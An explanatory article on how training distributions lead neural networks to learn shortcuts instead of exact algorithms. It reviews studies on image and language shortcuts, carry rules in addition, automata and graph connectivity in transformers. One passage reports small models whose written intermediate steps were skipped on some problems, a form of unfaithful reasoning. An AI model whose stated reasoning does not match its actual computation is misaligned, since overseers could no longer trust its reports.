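# How the training distribution decides whether a neural network learns a shortcut or an algorithm

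## Background: why one training set allows several solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples. The network produces an answer for an input, and an optimization procedure then changes the weights slightly to bring the answer closer to the correct one. After many such changes, the network usually does well on new inputs, but it may not compute the answers the way its designers intended, because very different rules can fit the same examples. In shortcut learning, the network learns a rule that works on inputs like the training examples but fails on others.

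In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. The network learned to use position. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance.

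### What training can tell apart

Nothing in those pictures favoured shape over position, because training lowers the network's average loss, a penalty for wrong answers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write this average as E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the network, X is an input, Y is its correct answer and ℓ is the loss. The average is over the training distribution, the probabilities with which different kinds of examples appear in training. A kind of example that makes up a tenth of the data has a tenth of the weight in the average, and a kind that never occurs has none.

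If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average losses of two rules differ by at most the probability of drawing an input on which they disagree. For the shape rule and the position rule in the stars-and-moons pictures, that probability is zero, so their average losses are equal. Real training uses smoother penalties and a finite sample, but evidence against a faulty rule still has to come from examples it gets wrong.

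In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted such examples in a dataset of ordinary English, where the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. A crude rule does well at this task: answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. In the training set, they found 2,158 sentence pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence had a negation, so another crude rule, about negation, could handle them. They then wrote new pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge". They tested four models that scored well on ordinary pairs, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. On most kinds of new pairs, the models were right less than 10% of the time, while guessing would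 give 50%.

### Why the usual test does not help

Developers usually check a trained network on a held-out test set, a random portion of the data that they keep out of training. This is an in-distribution test, because the examples are new but come from the training distribution. It detects a network that has only memorized its training examples. It cannot expose a rule that fails outside that distribution, because the inputs that would reveal the failure are as rare in the test set as they were in training. Exposing such a rule requires an out-of-distribution test, with examples from a different distribution, such as stars in the corners where training had only moons. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective, by definition, does not determine performance on such a test, because it measures error only on data from the training distribution.

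*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how much a training set can leave open. It reports the results of training BERT on the sentence task 100 times with the same data and the same starting weights for BERT itself. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top differed between runs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" against "the lawyer visited the doctor"), their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and the ordinary test scores could not be used to tell which models did better.

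D'Amour and colleagues call it underspecification when a training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, often by changing only the random seed. They distinguish it from cases where the shortcut scores better than the intended rule. Their example of the latter is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the best-scoring rule on that training distribution has to use the ink.

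A held-out score can even rank two models in the wrong order. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two search programs would do better on a given problem. Both programs use only the order of the values they compare, so stretching the scale of those values changes neither the programs' behaviour nor the correct prediction. The model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A second model, given only information that stretching doesn't change, scored 0.45 on both.

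### From photographs to tasks with a known algorithm

Long before 2020, researchers had described the problem as dataset bias, covariate shift, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Geirhos and colleagues grouped these under the name "shortcut learning" and collected examples from image and language models. One image classifier recognized cows by the grass around them and failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. BERT did better than chance at choosing the correct side of an argument by using the presence of the word "not".

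Geirhos and colleagues also argued that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts by themselves, and that the data are one influence alongside the architecture, the loss and the optimization method. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used the position rule for stars and moons. The problem persists in larger language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports models that rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area. However, it does not cover models trained to reason in steps, and it describes its results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative.

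Photographs and everyday sentences are difficult material for studying shortcut learning because nobody can write down the complete rule for the right answer, such as what makes a picture a picture of a cow. Geirhos and colleagues concede that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalize. Without a complete rule, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. All 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained got the same 526 ordinary test pairs wrong, but some of those pairs are arguably mislabeled.

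For tasks such as sorting, addition or finding a path through a maze, a short program gives the correct answer for every input. Experimenters can therefore set the exact proportions of easy and hard examples and construct inputs on which a suspected shortcut and the algorithm give different answers. They can also look inside the network for the algorithm's steps, to check whether it used the algorithm to reach a right answer. For such reasons, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose the task of deciding whether a chain of links joins two points in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. The task has an unambiguous algorithm that the network can provably carry out. It also has a shortcut, counting each point's links, that works on typical random graphs but fails on specially built ones.

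The drawback of studying small networks is that they differ from the systems people use. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares small networks trained from scratch with large language models answering the same tasks without written reasoning. The small networks learned to find the majority symbol in a long list and to look up an item by its position, but the language models failed at both as the lists grew. A result about small networks is therefore only a reason to look for the same thing in a large one.

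### How a transformer computes

Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be fragments of words, digits, or the links of a graph. It turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and its position in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates these lists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as communication through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so the stream at each position is the sum of the original list and everything that earlier layers have added.

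Attention moves information between positions. For a given position i, an attention head scores each position j for relevance (in language models, only the current and earlier ones) and converts the scores into weights α(i, j) that sum to one. Position i then receives a weighted average, the sum over j of α(i, j)·v(j), where v(j) is the content read from position j. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, the head copies from that position. Several heads run in parallel in a layer, and most transformers follow them with a small network that processes each position separately.

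A transformer does everything within a layer's attention step in parallel, so a computation in which each step needs the previous result must spread over successive layers. The number of layers is fixed (96 in GPT-3). Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the theorems that make this limit precise. With a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that take majority votes. Most theorists believe that many problems with fast ordinary algorithms lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

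Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, loosens this limit. The model appends each token it writes to its input, then runs all its layers again. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the transformer stays inside TC⁰, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. If the number can grow polynomially, transformers with a slightly idealized form of attention can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

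A model with room for more steps may not use them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small models trained to compute (a − b) × c modulo 38, with a − b written out first. When c is 0, 2 or 19, the result is zero unusually often, and the models relied more on skipping the intermediate step on those problems.

### Representable, learnable, preferred

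The theorems about depth concern which solutions are *representable* by a transformer, meaning that some setting of its weights carries them out. People often confuse this with two other properties. A solution is *learnable* if training, from an ordinary random start and with the available data, reaches such a setting. It is *preferred* if training reaches such a setting even though other solutions would also fit the examples.

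Training may fail to find a solution even when the network can represent it. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of transformer ability with experiments on 19 tasks and found that the theories' predictions were much more reliable for tasks they classed as hard than for tasks they classed as easy. A prediction that a task is easy often relies on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, which training may not find.

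Altabaa and colleagues' clearest case is parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, few enough for a network to store as a table. Yet across five runs, a four-layer transformer with 65,536 training examples reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy, even on its training data. They attribute this mainly to optimization. Another task was to decide whether a graph contains a particular link. The network failed when training scored only the final answer, but it succeeded when the feedback, and nothing else, was changed to cover every link.

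Training's preference among solutions is visible when the network fits the data but learns the wrong rule. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave BERT logic puzzles made of facts, if–then rules and a statement to prove or reject. The correct algorithm applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The researchers proved that an n-layer BERT can represent this algorithm for puzzles of up to n − 2 steps, and weights they set by hand solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

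Then they trained BERT in the normal way on puzzles of zero to six steps, which they generated by two methods. In one, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. In the other, they fixed the answers first and drew facts and rules to match. Either method can produce every puzzle in the space. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 2 steps | 6 steps |
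|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds together gave high scores on both. A slight change to the answers-first method then lowered accuracy at six steps to 55.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical regularities in the puzzles. Extra rules can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first data, "yes" was the more common answer for puzzles with more than 40 rules. A network can combine many such regularities into a good guess without carrying out a proof. Training did not rule out this guessing, even though every puzzle had some chance of appearing, because the average loss weights puzzles by how often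 they appear, and puzzles where the guess fails were rare.

The experiment doesn't show whether any choice of puzzles would have led BERT to learn the algorithm, and Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that adding more kinds of puzzles would. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in graph connectivity, with near-perfect scores on held-out graphs from the training distribution and near-total failure on graphs from other distributions. In their case, though, changing the selection of training graphs was enough for the same kind of network to learn the algorithm.

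## What counts as a shortcut and what counts as an algorithm

Zhang and colleagues could tell that BERT had not learned to reason because they knew the right answer to every possible logic puzzle. The definitions of "shortcut" and "algorithmic solution" depend on this kind of complete knowledge. They need a set of valid inputs, the right answer g(x) to each input x, and a limit N on the size of the inputs. If f(x) is the network's answer, then:

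- The network has an *algorithmic solution* up to size N if f(x) = g(x) for every valid input x of size at most N.
- The network has a *shortcut* if its average loss on the training distribution is low, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some valid input x of size at most N.

A network that does badly on the training distribution has neither, because it hasn't learned the task.

Both definitions are about answers, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same answers. A *statistical heuristic* uses something that usually goes with the right answer, such as the number of rules in a logic puzzle. A *lookup table* stores the answers to particular cases. A *collection of partial rules* narrows down the answer with many rules, none sufficient alone. A *parallel solution* is right on every input but takes fewer sequential steps than the textbook procedure. Statistical heuristics are always shortcuts, and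 parallel solutions are always algorithms. A table or a collection of rules is an algorithm if it covers every case and a shortcut otherwise.

### Carrying in addition

In the addition of long numbers, a rule can be right almost all the time and still be a shortcut. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let t(i) be the sum of the two digits in column i, and let c(i) be the carry into that column, with c(0) = 0. The answer's digit in column i is the last digit of t(i) + c(i). The next carry, c(i+1), is 1 if t(i) + c(i) is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

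Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less and never produce a carry, 45 sum to 10 or more and always produce one, and the other 10 sum to 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one. With random digits, the probability that a column's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry is therefore 1/10. The probability P that a column far from the right edge receives a carry satisfies P = 0.45 + 0.1P, so P = 0.5.

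Suppose a rule works out the carry into a column from only the k columns to its right. If any of those columns does not sum to 9, the nearest such column determines the carry, and the rule is right. If each of the k columns sums to 9, the rule assumes there is no carry. This is wrong when a carry comes from further away, so the rule gets about 0.5 × 10⁻ᵏ of the digits wrong.

| Columns used (k) | Wrong digits in long random sums | Answer to 999999 + 1 |
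|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 999990 |
| 1 | 5% | 999900 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 999000 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 990000 |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.00005% | 1000000 |

With k = 5, the rule gets 99.9995% of digits right but computes 999999 + 1 as zero. With k = 6, it gets that sum right but fails on 9999999 + 1. The rule is always right for numbers of up to k digits, because no column has more than k others to its right. It is therefore an algorithmic solution for N = k and a shortcut for any larger N.

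Suppose that someone replaces a fraction q of the random training sums with long-carry sums, in which a carry travels from the far right to the far left. The rule gets the leftmost digit wrong in all of these, provided they have more than k digits. Its error on that digit becomes

E = (1 − q) × 0.5 × 10⁻ᵏ + q.

For k = 3, making 1% of the sums long-carry sums raises the error from 0.05% to about 1.05%, which is 21 times as much.

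The added sums also change how much a better rule would reduce the error. On random sums, raising k by one lowers the error by 0.45 × 10⁻ᵏ, so each further column helps a tenth as much as the one before. If the carries in the added sums travel through 1 to 20 columns, with each distance equally common, each further column up to 20 lowers the error by another q/20. If they all travel through exactly 20 columns, the network gains nothing from them until k passes 20.

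This calculation gives the penalty for keeping the rule, but it doesn't predict what the network will learn instead. If the added sums were all of the form 999…9 + 1, for example, the network could keep the rule and store an exception for them.

### Carry rules in trained networks

Researchers have found rules of this kind in real networks. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums. They concluded that it computed each middle digit of the answer from three columns, the digit's own and the two to its right, so k = 2. The network did well on sums like 45 + 55 but badly on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry travels further. A rule with k = 2 would get about 98.7% of random five-digit sums entirely right, close to the 99% that *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024)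 gives for the one-layer network.

To remove these failures, Quirke and colleagues changed 60% of the training data to include more of the hard cases, for example by altering digits in some sums so that randomly chosen columns summed to 9. They also made the networks larger. In smaller networks, including more long carries in the training data made training faster but did not lower the final loss. Their 46 models, which included both larger and smaller networks, did addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them got fewer than ten of a million test questions wrong.

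Even that score would not rule out a shortcut if the test questions were random, because a rule with k = 6 would get only three or four of a million random 13-digit sums wrong. Better evidence comes from specially built sums such as 555555555 + 444444448, which their models got right, and from the computations they found inside the networks.

Language models seem to use a shorter version of the rule. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write an answer one digit at a time from the left. They proposed that these models use only the next column (k = 1) and guess when that column sums to 9. In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to 9, so the shorter rule can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. On sums built to test this, the models did well when the tens column did not sum to 9 and had trouble when it did,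 whether or not there was a carry.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that such a rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation assumes that all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, are equally likely. With random digits, the sum is 9 one time in ten, so the rule would score only 95%. Three of the four models' scores are at least two points higher, which suggests that the models do somewhat better than guess when the sum is 9.

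Carries do not explain every failure on long sums. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all the failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But a random 20-digit sum has about ten carries, so this is weak evidence that carries cause the failures, unless many of the test sums had fewer. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports no significant difference between errors with and without carries.

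### Stored answers and partial rules

A lookup table can be part of an algorithm. The textbook method of addition uses a table of the 100 sums of two digits, which never causes an error because it is complete. A complete table of five-digit sums would need ten billion entries, while the models of Quirke and colleagues have about ten million weights and saw less than 1% of the questions in training. A network that had only stored its training sums would fail on new ones from the same distribution, so it would not even have a shortcut. A partial table is a shortcut when it covers most of the training distribution.

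Collections of partial rules are harder to classify. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models read each number as a single token instead of a series of digits. To find the parts of a model responsible for its answers, the researchers replaced one part's activity with that part's activity on another prompt and checked whether the answer changed, a method called activation patching.

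In Llama3-8B, the attention heads only brought the two numbers and the operator together. The small networks in the middle and late layers then produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, a particular remainder, or particular digits. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to patterns like these. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other prompts.

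Rules like these can combine to give a correct answer. The answer to 226 − 68 is between 150 and 180 and ends in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. It must also have a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and only 158 does. A large enough set of such rules would be exact for all numbers up to some limit, and would then be an algorithm, although an unusual one.

Llama3-8B's set of rules was imprecise. On numbers from 0 to 300, the model was right on 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. The prompts it got wrong matched slightly more neurons on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected that the failures came from prompts that matched too few of the rules. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker on the prompts the model got wrong.

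Some of the scores may also partly reflect a statistical heuristic. The model GPT-J got 23% of additions right but 64% of divisions. The researchers point out that half the division prompts have the answer 0, because the researchers count only the whole-number part of the result.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. They caution that people chose the categories of patterns and that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

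### Exact solutions that take fewer steps

A procedure can also be faster than the textbook one and just as accurate. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies finite automata, simple machines that read inputs one at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. The state after t inputs is q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)), where σ(t) is the input at step t and δ is a fixed table of transitions.

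Carrying in addition is an example. The state is the carry, and each column is an input. A column that sums to 8 or less sets the carry to 0, a column that sums to 10 or more sets it to 1, and a column that sums to 9 leaves it unchanged.

A transformer that worked through T inputs in order, using one layer for each, would need T layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives exactly the right states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. They prove that about log T layers are always enough. They treat each input as a function that maps each state to the next. Two such functions can be combined into one without knowing the starting state. The first layers combine the functions for neighbouring inputs in pairs, the next combine pairs into fours, and so on, so eight inputs take three rounds and a thousand take ten.

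The exact addition networks of Quirke and colleagues use the same ingredients. The researchers describe each column as 0 (no carry), 1 (carry) or U (uncertain, because it sums to 9). When a column is combined with the next one to its right, the result is the left column's value unless that is U, in which case it is the right column's value. In 999999 + 1, five U's followed by a 1 give 1. The result is the same however the columns are grouped, so they need not be combined one at a time. All 27 accurate models that could add had parts for these operations, although the researchers tested the flow of carries closely in only four.

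For many automata, the number of layers does not have to grow with T. Liu and colleagues prove this for a class they call solvable, which they build from two components that one layer can compute. One is a memory that keeps the last value written to it. The carry in addition is an example, since a layer can compute it by finding the nearest column to the right that does not sum to 9 and checking whether that column sums to 10 or more. The other is a counter that returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. Parity needs such a counter, which one layer can compute by using attention to count the ones and its small network to turn the count into "odd" or "even".

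The remaining automata need more layers as T grows, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class of problems that contains it. Theorists doubt that the two are equal. One of these automata tracks the order of five objects while the inputs rearrange them in any way.

By the definitions above, all these constructions are algorithmic solutions, because they give the right state for every sequence of length T. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a solution that takes fewer steps, and they contrast this with Geirhos and colleagues' use of the word.

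### What training finds

Liu and colleagues proved that the exact constructions exist, then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. They used random sequences of 100 inputs and gave the networks the correct state at every position as feedback. For each automaton, the best training run scored over 99% on new sequences of the same kind, but a typical run could be much worse. On parity with four layers, the best of 20 runs scored 100% and the median was 80.9%.

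They then tested parity on different distributions. The training strings had 40 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the test strings, the probability of a 1 ranged from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell as this probability moved away from 50%, and it also fell sharply on strings longer than 40 bits. An LSTM, a network that updates an internal state one input at a time, made no errors on any of these tests.

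The transformers probably counted the ones and then used a learned table to decide whether each count was odd or even. Only about one in 1,500 random 40-bit strings has fewer than 10 or more than 30 ones, so the transformers rarely saw those counts at the end of a string during training. Accuracy was indeed lower on strings with unusual counts. Liu and colleagues did not confirm the counting by looking inside the parity networks. But if they are right, these networks had a shortcut in both senses, because they took fewer steps than the textbook procedure and were wrong on some valid inputs.

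The researchers also pushed the transformers towards the step-by-step solution by having them write out the state after each input and biasing their attention towards recent tokens. With both changes, accuracy stayed perfect on unusual counts and longer strings. Writing out the states without the attention bias did not help on longer strings, because a network can compute the answer as before without using them.

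### Borderline cases

Whether a parallel method is "step by step" depends on how we define a step. Combining inputs in pairs takes steps in the sense that each round needs the results of the previous one. But it does not go through the automaton's states in order, so someone looking inside the network for carries computed one after another might not find them.

A parallel method isn't necessarily fragile. Computing parity one bit at a time requires learning only four cases (two states and two inputs), and almost any training set covers them. A parallel method that combines inputs in pairs also has four cases, because each half of a pair either keeps the state or flips it. Counting needs a separate entry for every possible count, or 41 entries for 40-bit strings, and some of these counts rarely occur. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pairwise construction might help build fast solutions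 that still work when the distribution changes, but they leave this to future work.

For photographs, it is hard to define a shortcut without mentioning the solution that the designers intended, because nobody can write down the complete rule. For addition, such a definition would wrongly count the left-to-right method that Quirke and colleagues found as a shortcut, because the method was new to them, even though it is exact.

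Transformers don't naturally follow the textbook order either. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers. The networks learned the highest digit of the answer first and the lowest last, even when they had to write the lowest digit first. Zhao and colleagues argue that such learning orders can cause errors. For example, when their networks learned to sort, they picked up several skills at once and sometimes produced a number that mixed the digits of two inputs. Such an output shows that the network has no algorithmic solution. The unusual learning order may help explain the error, but it would not be a fault in a network that made no errors.

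Intention matters when people choose the task. If Geirhos and colleagues had wanted a network to report an object's position, the position rule for stars and moons would have been the right solution.

A mechanism may also fail at random. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked large language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Some errors came from shifting one number sideways before adding. Others, including most of Claude Opus 4.1's, came from carrying when a column totaled 9 or failing to carry when it totaled 10.

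These carry errors were spread roughly as if each such column went wrong independently with some probability p, so that the chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This looks more like a correct procedure carried out unreliably than a rule that always fails on certain sums. However, the models answered each sum only once, so we can't tell whether the same sums would fail again. In either case the models do not have an algorithmic solution, but someone could construct sums that fail every time only if the errors come from such a rule.

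Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that a model generalizes beyond its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data, so accuracy within a region is not enough. One of their examples, a small network trained to compute x² for x between −1 and 4, was exactly right only at isolated points, with errors of up to 0.27 between them. In their view, turning a network's approximate output into a definite label does not make it exact.

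For tasks like addition, this test is stricter than necessary up to size N, because the answer consists of digits and a network whose internal values are slightly off can still give the right digit every time. Beyond N, Rocha and colleagues have a point, because right answers on small inputs do not guarantee right answers on larger ones. A network with a fixed number of layers may reach a limit even when it has learned a correct method. For instance, if each layer combines inputs in pairs, L layers can cover only 2ᴸ inputs. The transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on graph connectivity have a similar limit.

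## Examples too hard for the network: the case of graph connectivity

In graph connectivity, a transformer's number of layers limits how many links it can follow along a path. Ye and colleagues calculated this limit for a simplified transformer and used it to explain why a network learns the algorithm from some training graphs and a shortcut from others.

### The task and the failure

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of links leads from one to the other. A component is a group of connected nodes with no links to the rest of the graph, and a connected graph has only one component. The task is to decide whether each pair of nodes is connected.

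The network receives the graph as a square table, the adjacency matrix A. Entry A(i, j) is 1 if nodes i and j are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Each row of the table is one token. The network returns a second table, in which the score should be positive for every connected pair and for no other pair. Ye and colleagues count a graph as solved only if the network gets every pair right.

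The networks were two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each of the 190 possible links was present independently with probability 0.08. The training set had a billion graphs, each used once, out of more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of this size, so a network could not do well by storing answers. The networks solved almost all new random graphs of the same kind.

The researchers then tested the networks on two kinds of graph that random linking almost never produces. One kind had two separate chains of ten nodes. The other had two separate cliques of ten nodes, meaning groups in which every node is linked to every other. The networks solved almost none of either kind. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

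A node in the random graphs has about 1.5 links on average, and about one node in five has none. Nodes with several links tend to belong to the same large component, so the link-counting shortcut is to guess that two nodes are connected if both have many links. In the two cliques, every node has nine links, so the shortcut wrongly predicts that nodes in different cliques are connected. In the two chains, every node except the four ends has two links, so the shortcut can hardly distinguish the 90 pairs within a chain from the 100 pairs in different chains.

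### How far a layer reaches

Raising A to a high enough power solves the task exactly. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ is the number of k-step walks from i to j, where each step follows a link or stays in place. This number is positive exactly when j is at most k links away from i. In a graph of n nodes, no shortest path has more than n − 1 links, so Aⁿ⁻¹ gives the right answer for every pair.

To find out how much of this a transformer can do, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified version called the Disentangled Transformer. It places each layer's result beside the earlier ones instead of adding it to the residual stream, so each result is easier to trace. It also leaves out the small networks that follow attention. Any transformer with only attention layers can take this form.

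The network starts with two blocks side by side, h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each layer has one matrix of weights, W, and works in three steps:

1. It computes a table of attention scores, S = h W hᵀ (hᵀ is h with rows and columns exchanged), and sets any negative score to zero.
2. It computes S h / n. For each node, this is a sum of all the nodes' rows in h, weighted by the attention scores.
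3. It appends the result to h, which doubles the width of h.

After the last layer, the network adds up all the n × n blocks in h, and the total at (i, j) is its score for that pair.

Suppose there is one layer and W is itself an identity matrix. The attention scores are then S = I·I + A·A = I + A². Multiplying S by the two blocks of h gives I + A² and A + A³. With the two original blocks, the output is

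I + A + (I + A + A² + A³) / n.

The highest power is A³, so the network gives a positive score to every pair of nodes at most three links apart and zero to every other pair. The table shows this for node 1 of the five-node chain 1–2–3–4–5.

| Walks from node 1 to | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (no steps) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (one step) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
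| A² (two steps) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ (three steps) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

One layer reaches three links because it uses A three times. The attention score between nodes i and k is positive if some node is within one link of both, so k can be two links from i. Node i then receives k's row, which covers nodes one link further away.

A second layer does the same with blocks that already reach three links, so it reaches nine, and a third reaches 27. In general, if the blocks entering a layer contain Aᵐ, the blocks leaving it contain A³ᵐ. With identity weights throughout, L layers therefore solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ links apart. Standard graph neural networks pass information along one link per layer, so L layers reach only L links.

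### Why other weights reach no further

Ye and colleagues also proved that no other choice of nonnegative weights does better. For any such weights, the network makes a mistake on some graph whose connected nodes are all at most 3ᴸ + 1 links apart. The mistake can be reporting a connection that doesn't exist or missing one that does.

Suppose first that, on some graph, a layer of the network gives a positive attention score to two nodes in different components. We can trace the entries that produced this score back through the earlier layers to the input, and they involve at most 4 × 3ᴸ⁻¹ nodes. Because no weight is negative, nothing in the rest of the graph can cancel the score. So if we copy those nodes and the links between them into a new graph, and arrange other nodes in a separate chain of 3ᴸ + 1 links, the network will still wrongly connect the original two nodes.

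Suppose the network never gives a nonzero score to two unconnected nodes, on any graph. Information about a node then stays within its component, and each layer can at most triple the distance it has travelled. Two nodes 3ᴸ + 1 links apart therefore still have a score of zero after L layers, and the network wrongly treats them as unconnected.

The construction needs enough nodes for both the copied piece and the long chain. For a network with L layers, (7/3) × 3ᴸ + 2 nodes are enough, or 9 nodes for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three.

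The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two of its connected nodes, so it is finite even if the graph has several components. Ye and colleagues define a network's *capacity* as the largest diameter d for which some setting of its weights lets it solve every graph of diameter d or less. For the Disentangled Transformer with nonnegative weights, the capacity is 3ᴸ. A connected pair is *within capacity* if the two nodes are at most 3ᴸ links apart, and *beyond capacity* otherwise. A graph is beyond capacity if any of its connected pairs is.

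Earlier theory had established only that the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the number of nodes. An exact figure lets an experimenter sort the training graphs into those the network can solve and those it can't. It also makes the original failure more puzzling, because the ends of a ten-node chain are nine links apart, the most a two-layer network can handle, and every connected pair in the cliques is one link apart.

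### The local and global channels

The identity weights are one possible solution, but training starts from random weights and may end at different ones. To follow what training does, Ye and colleagues looked for a simpler description of W. Renumbering the nodes of a graph does not change which of them are connected, so how a network treats the nodes should not depend on their numbers.

They proved that if every layer has this symmetry and the weights are nonnegative, each n × n block of W has one value along its diagonal and one value everywhere else. Such a block is a multiple of I plus a multiple of J, the all-ones matrix. With one layer and eight nodes, W has 256 entries, but the symmetry leaves only eight free numbers, four that multiply I and four that multiply J.

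The parts of W that multiply I form a local channel, which the researchers call the algorithmic channel. It combines information only along links, so it produces powers of A and never gives a positive score to a pair of nodes in different components. The identity weights use only this channel.

The parts that multiply J form a global channel, or heuristic channel. It ignores which nodes have links to which. In a one-layer network, it adds

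b₁ + b₂d(i) + b₃d(j) + b₄d(i)d(j)

to the attention score between nodes i and j. Here b₁ to b₄ are the channel's four weights, and d(i) is the sum of row i of A, which is the number of links at node i plus one. The channel therefore carries out the link-counting shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues, in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, an earlier version of the study, show that the channel can also use the number of longer walks that start at each node. That number is a measure of how well linked the node's surroundings are.

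The two ends of a five-node chain are connected, but they are four links apart, so the local channel of a one-layer network gives them a score of zero whatever its weights. Only the global channel can connect them. In a graph of two separate triangles, the local channel also gives a score of zero to two nodes in different triangles, which is correct because no path joins them.

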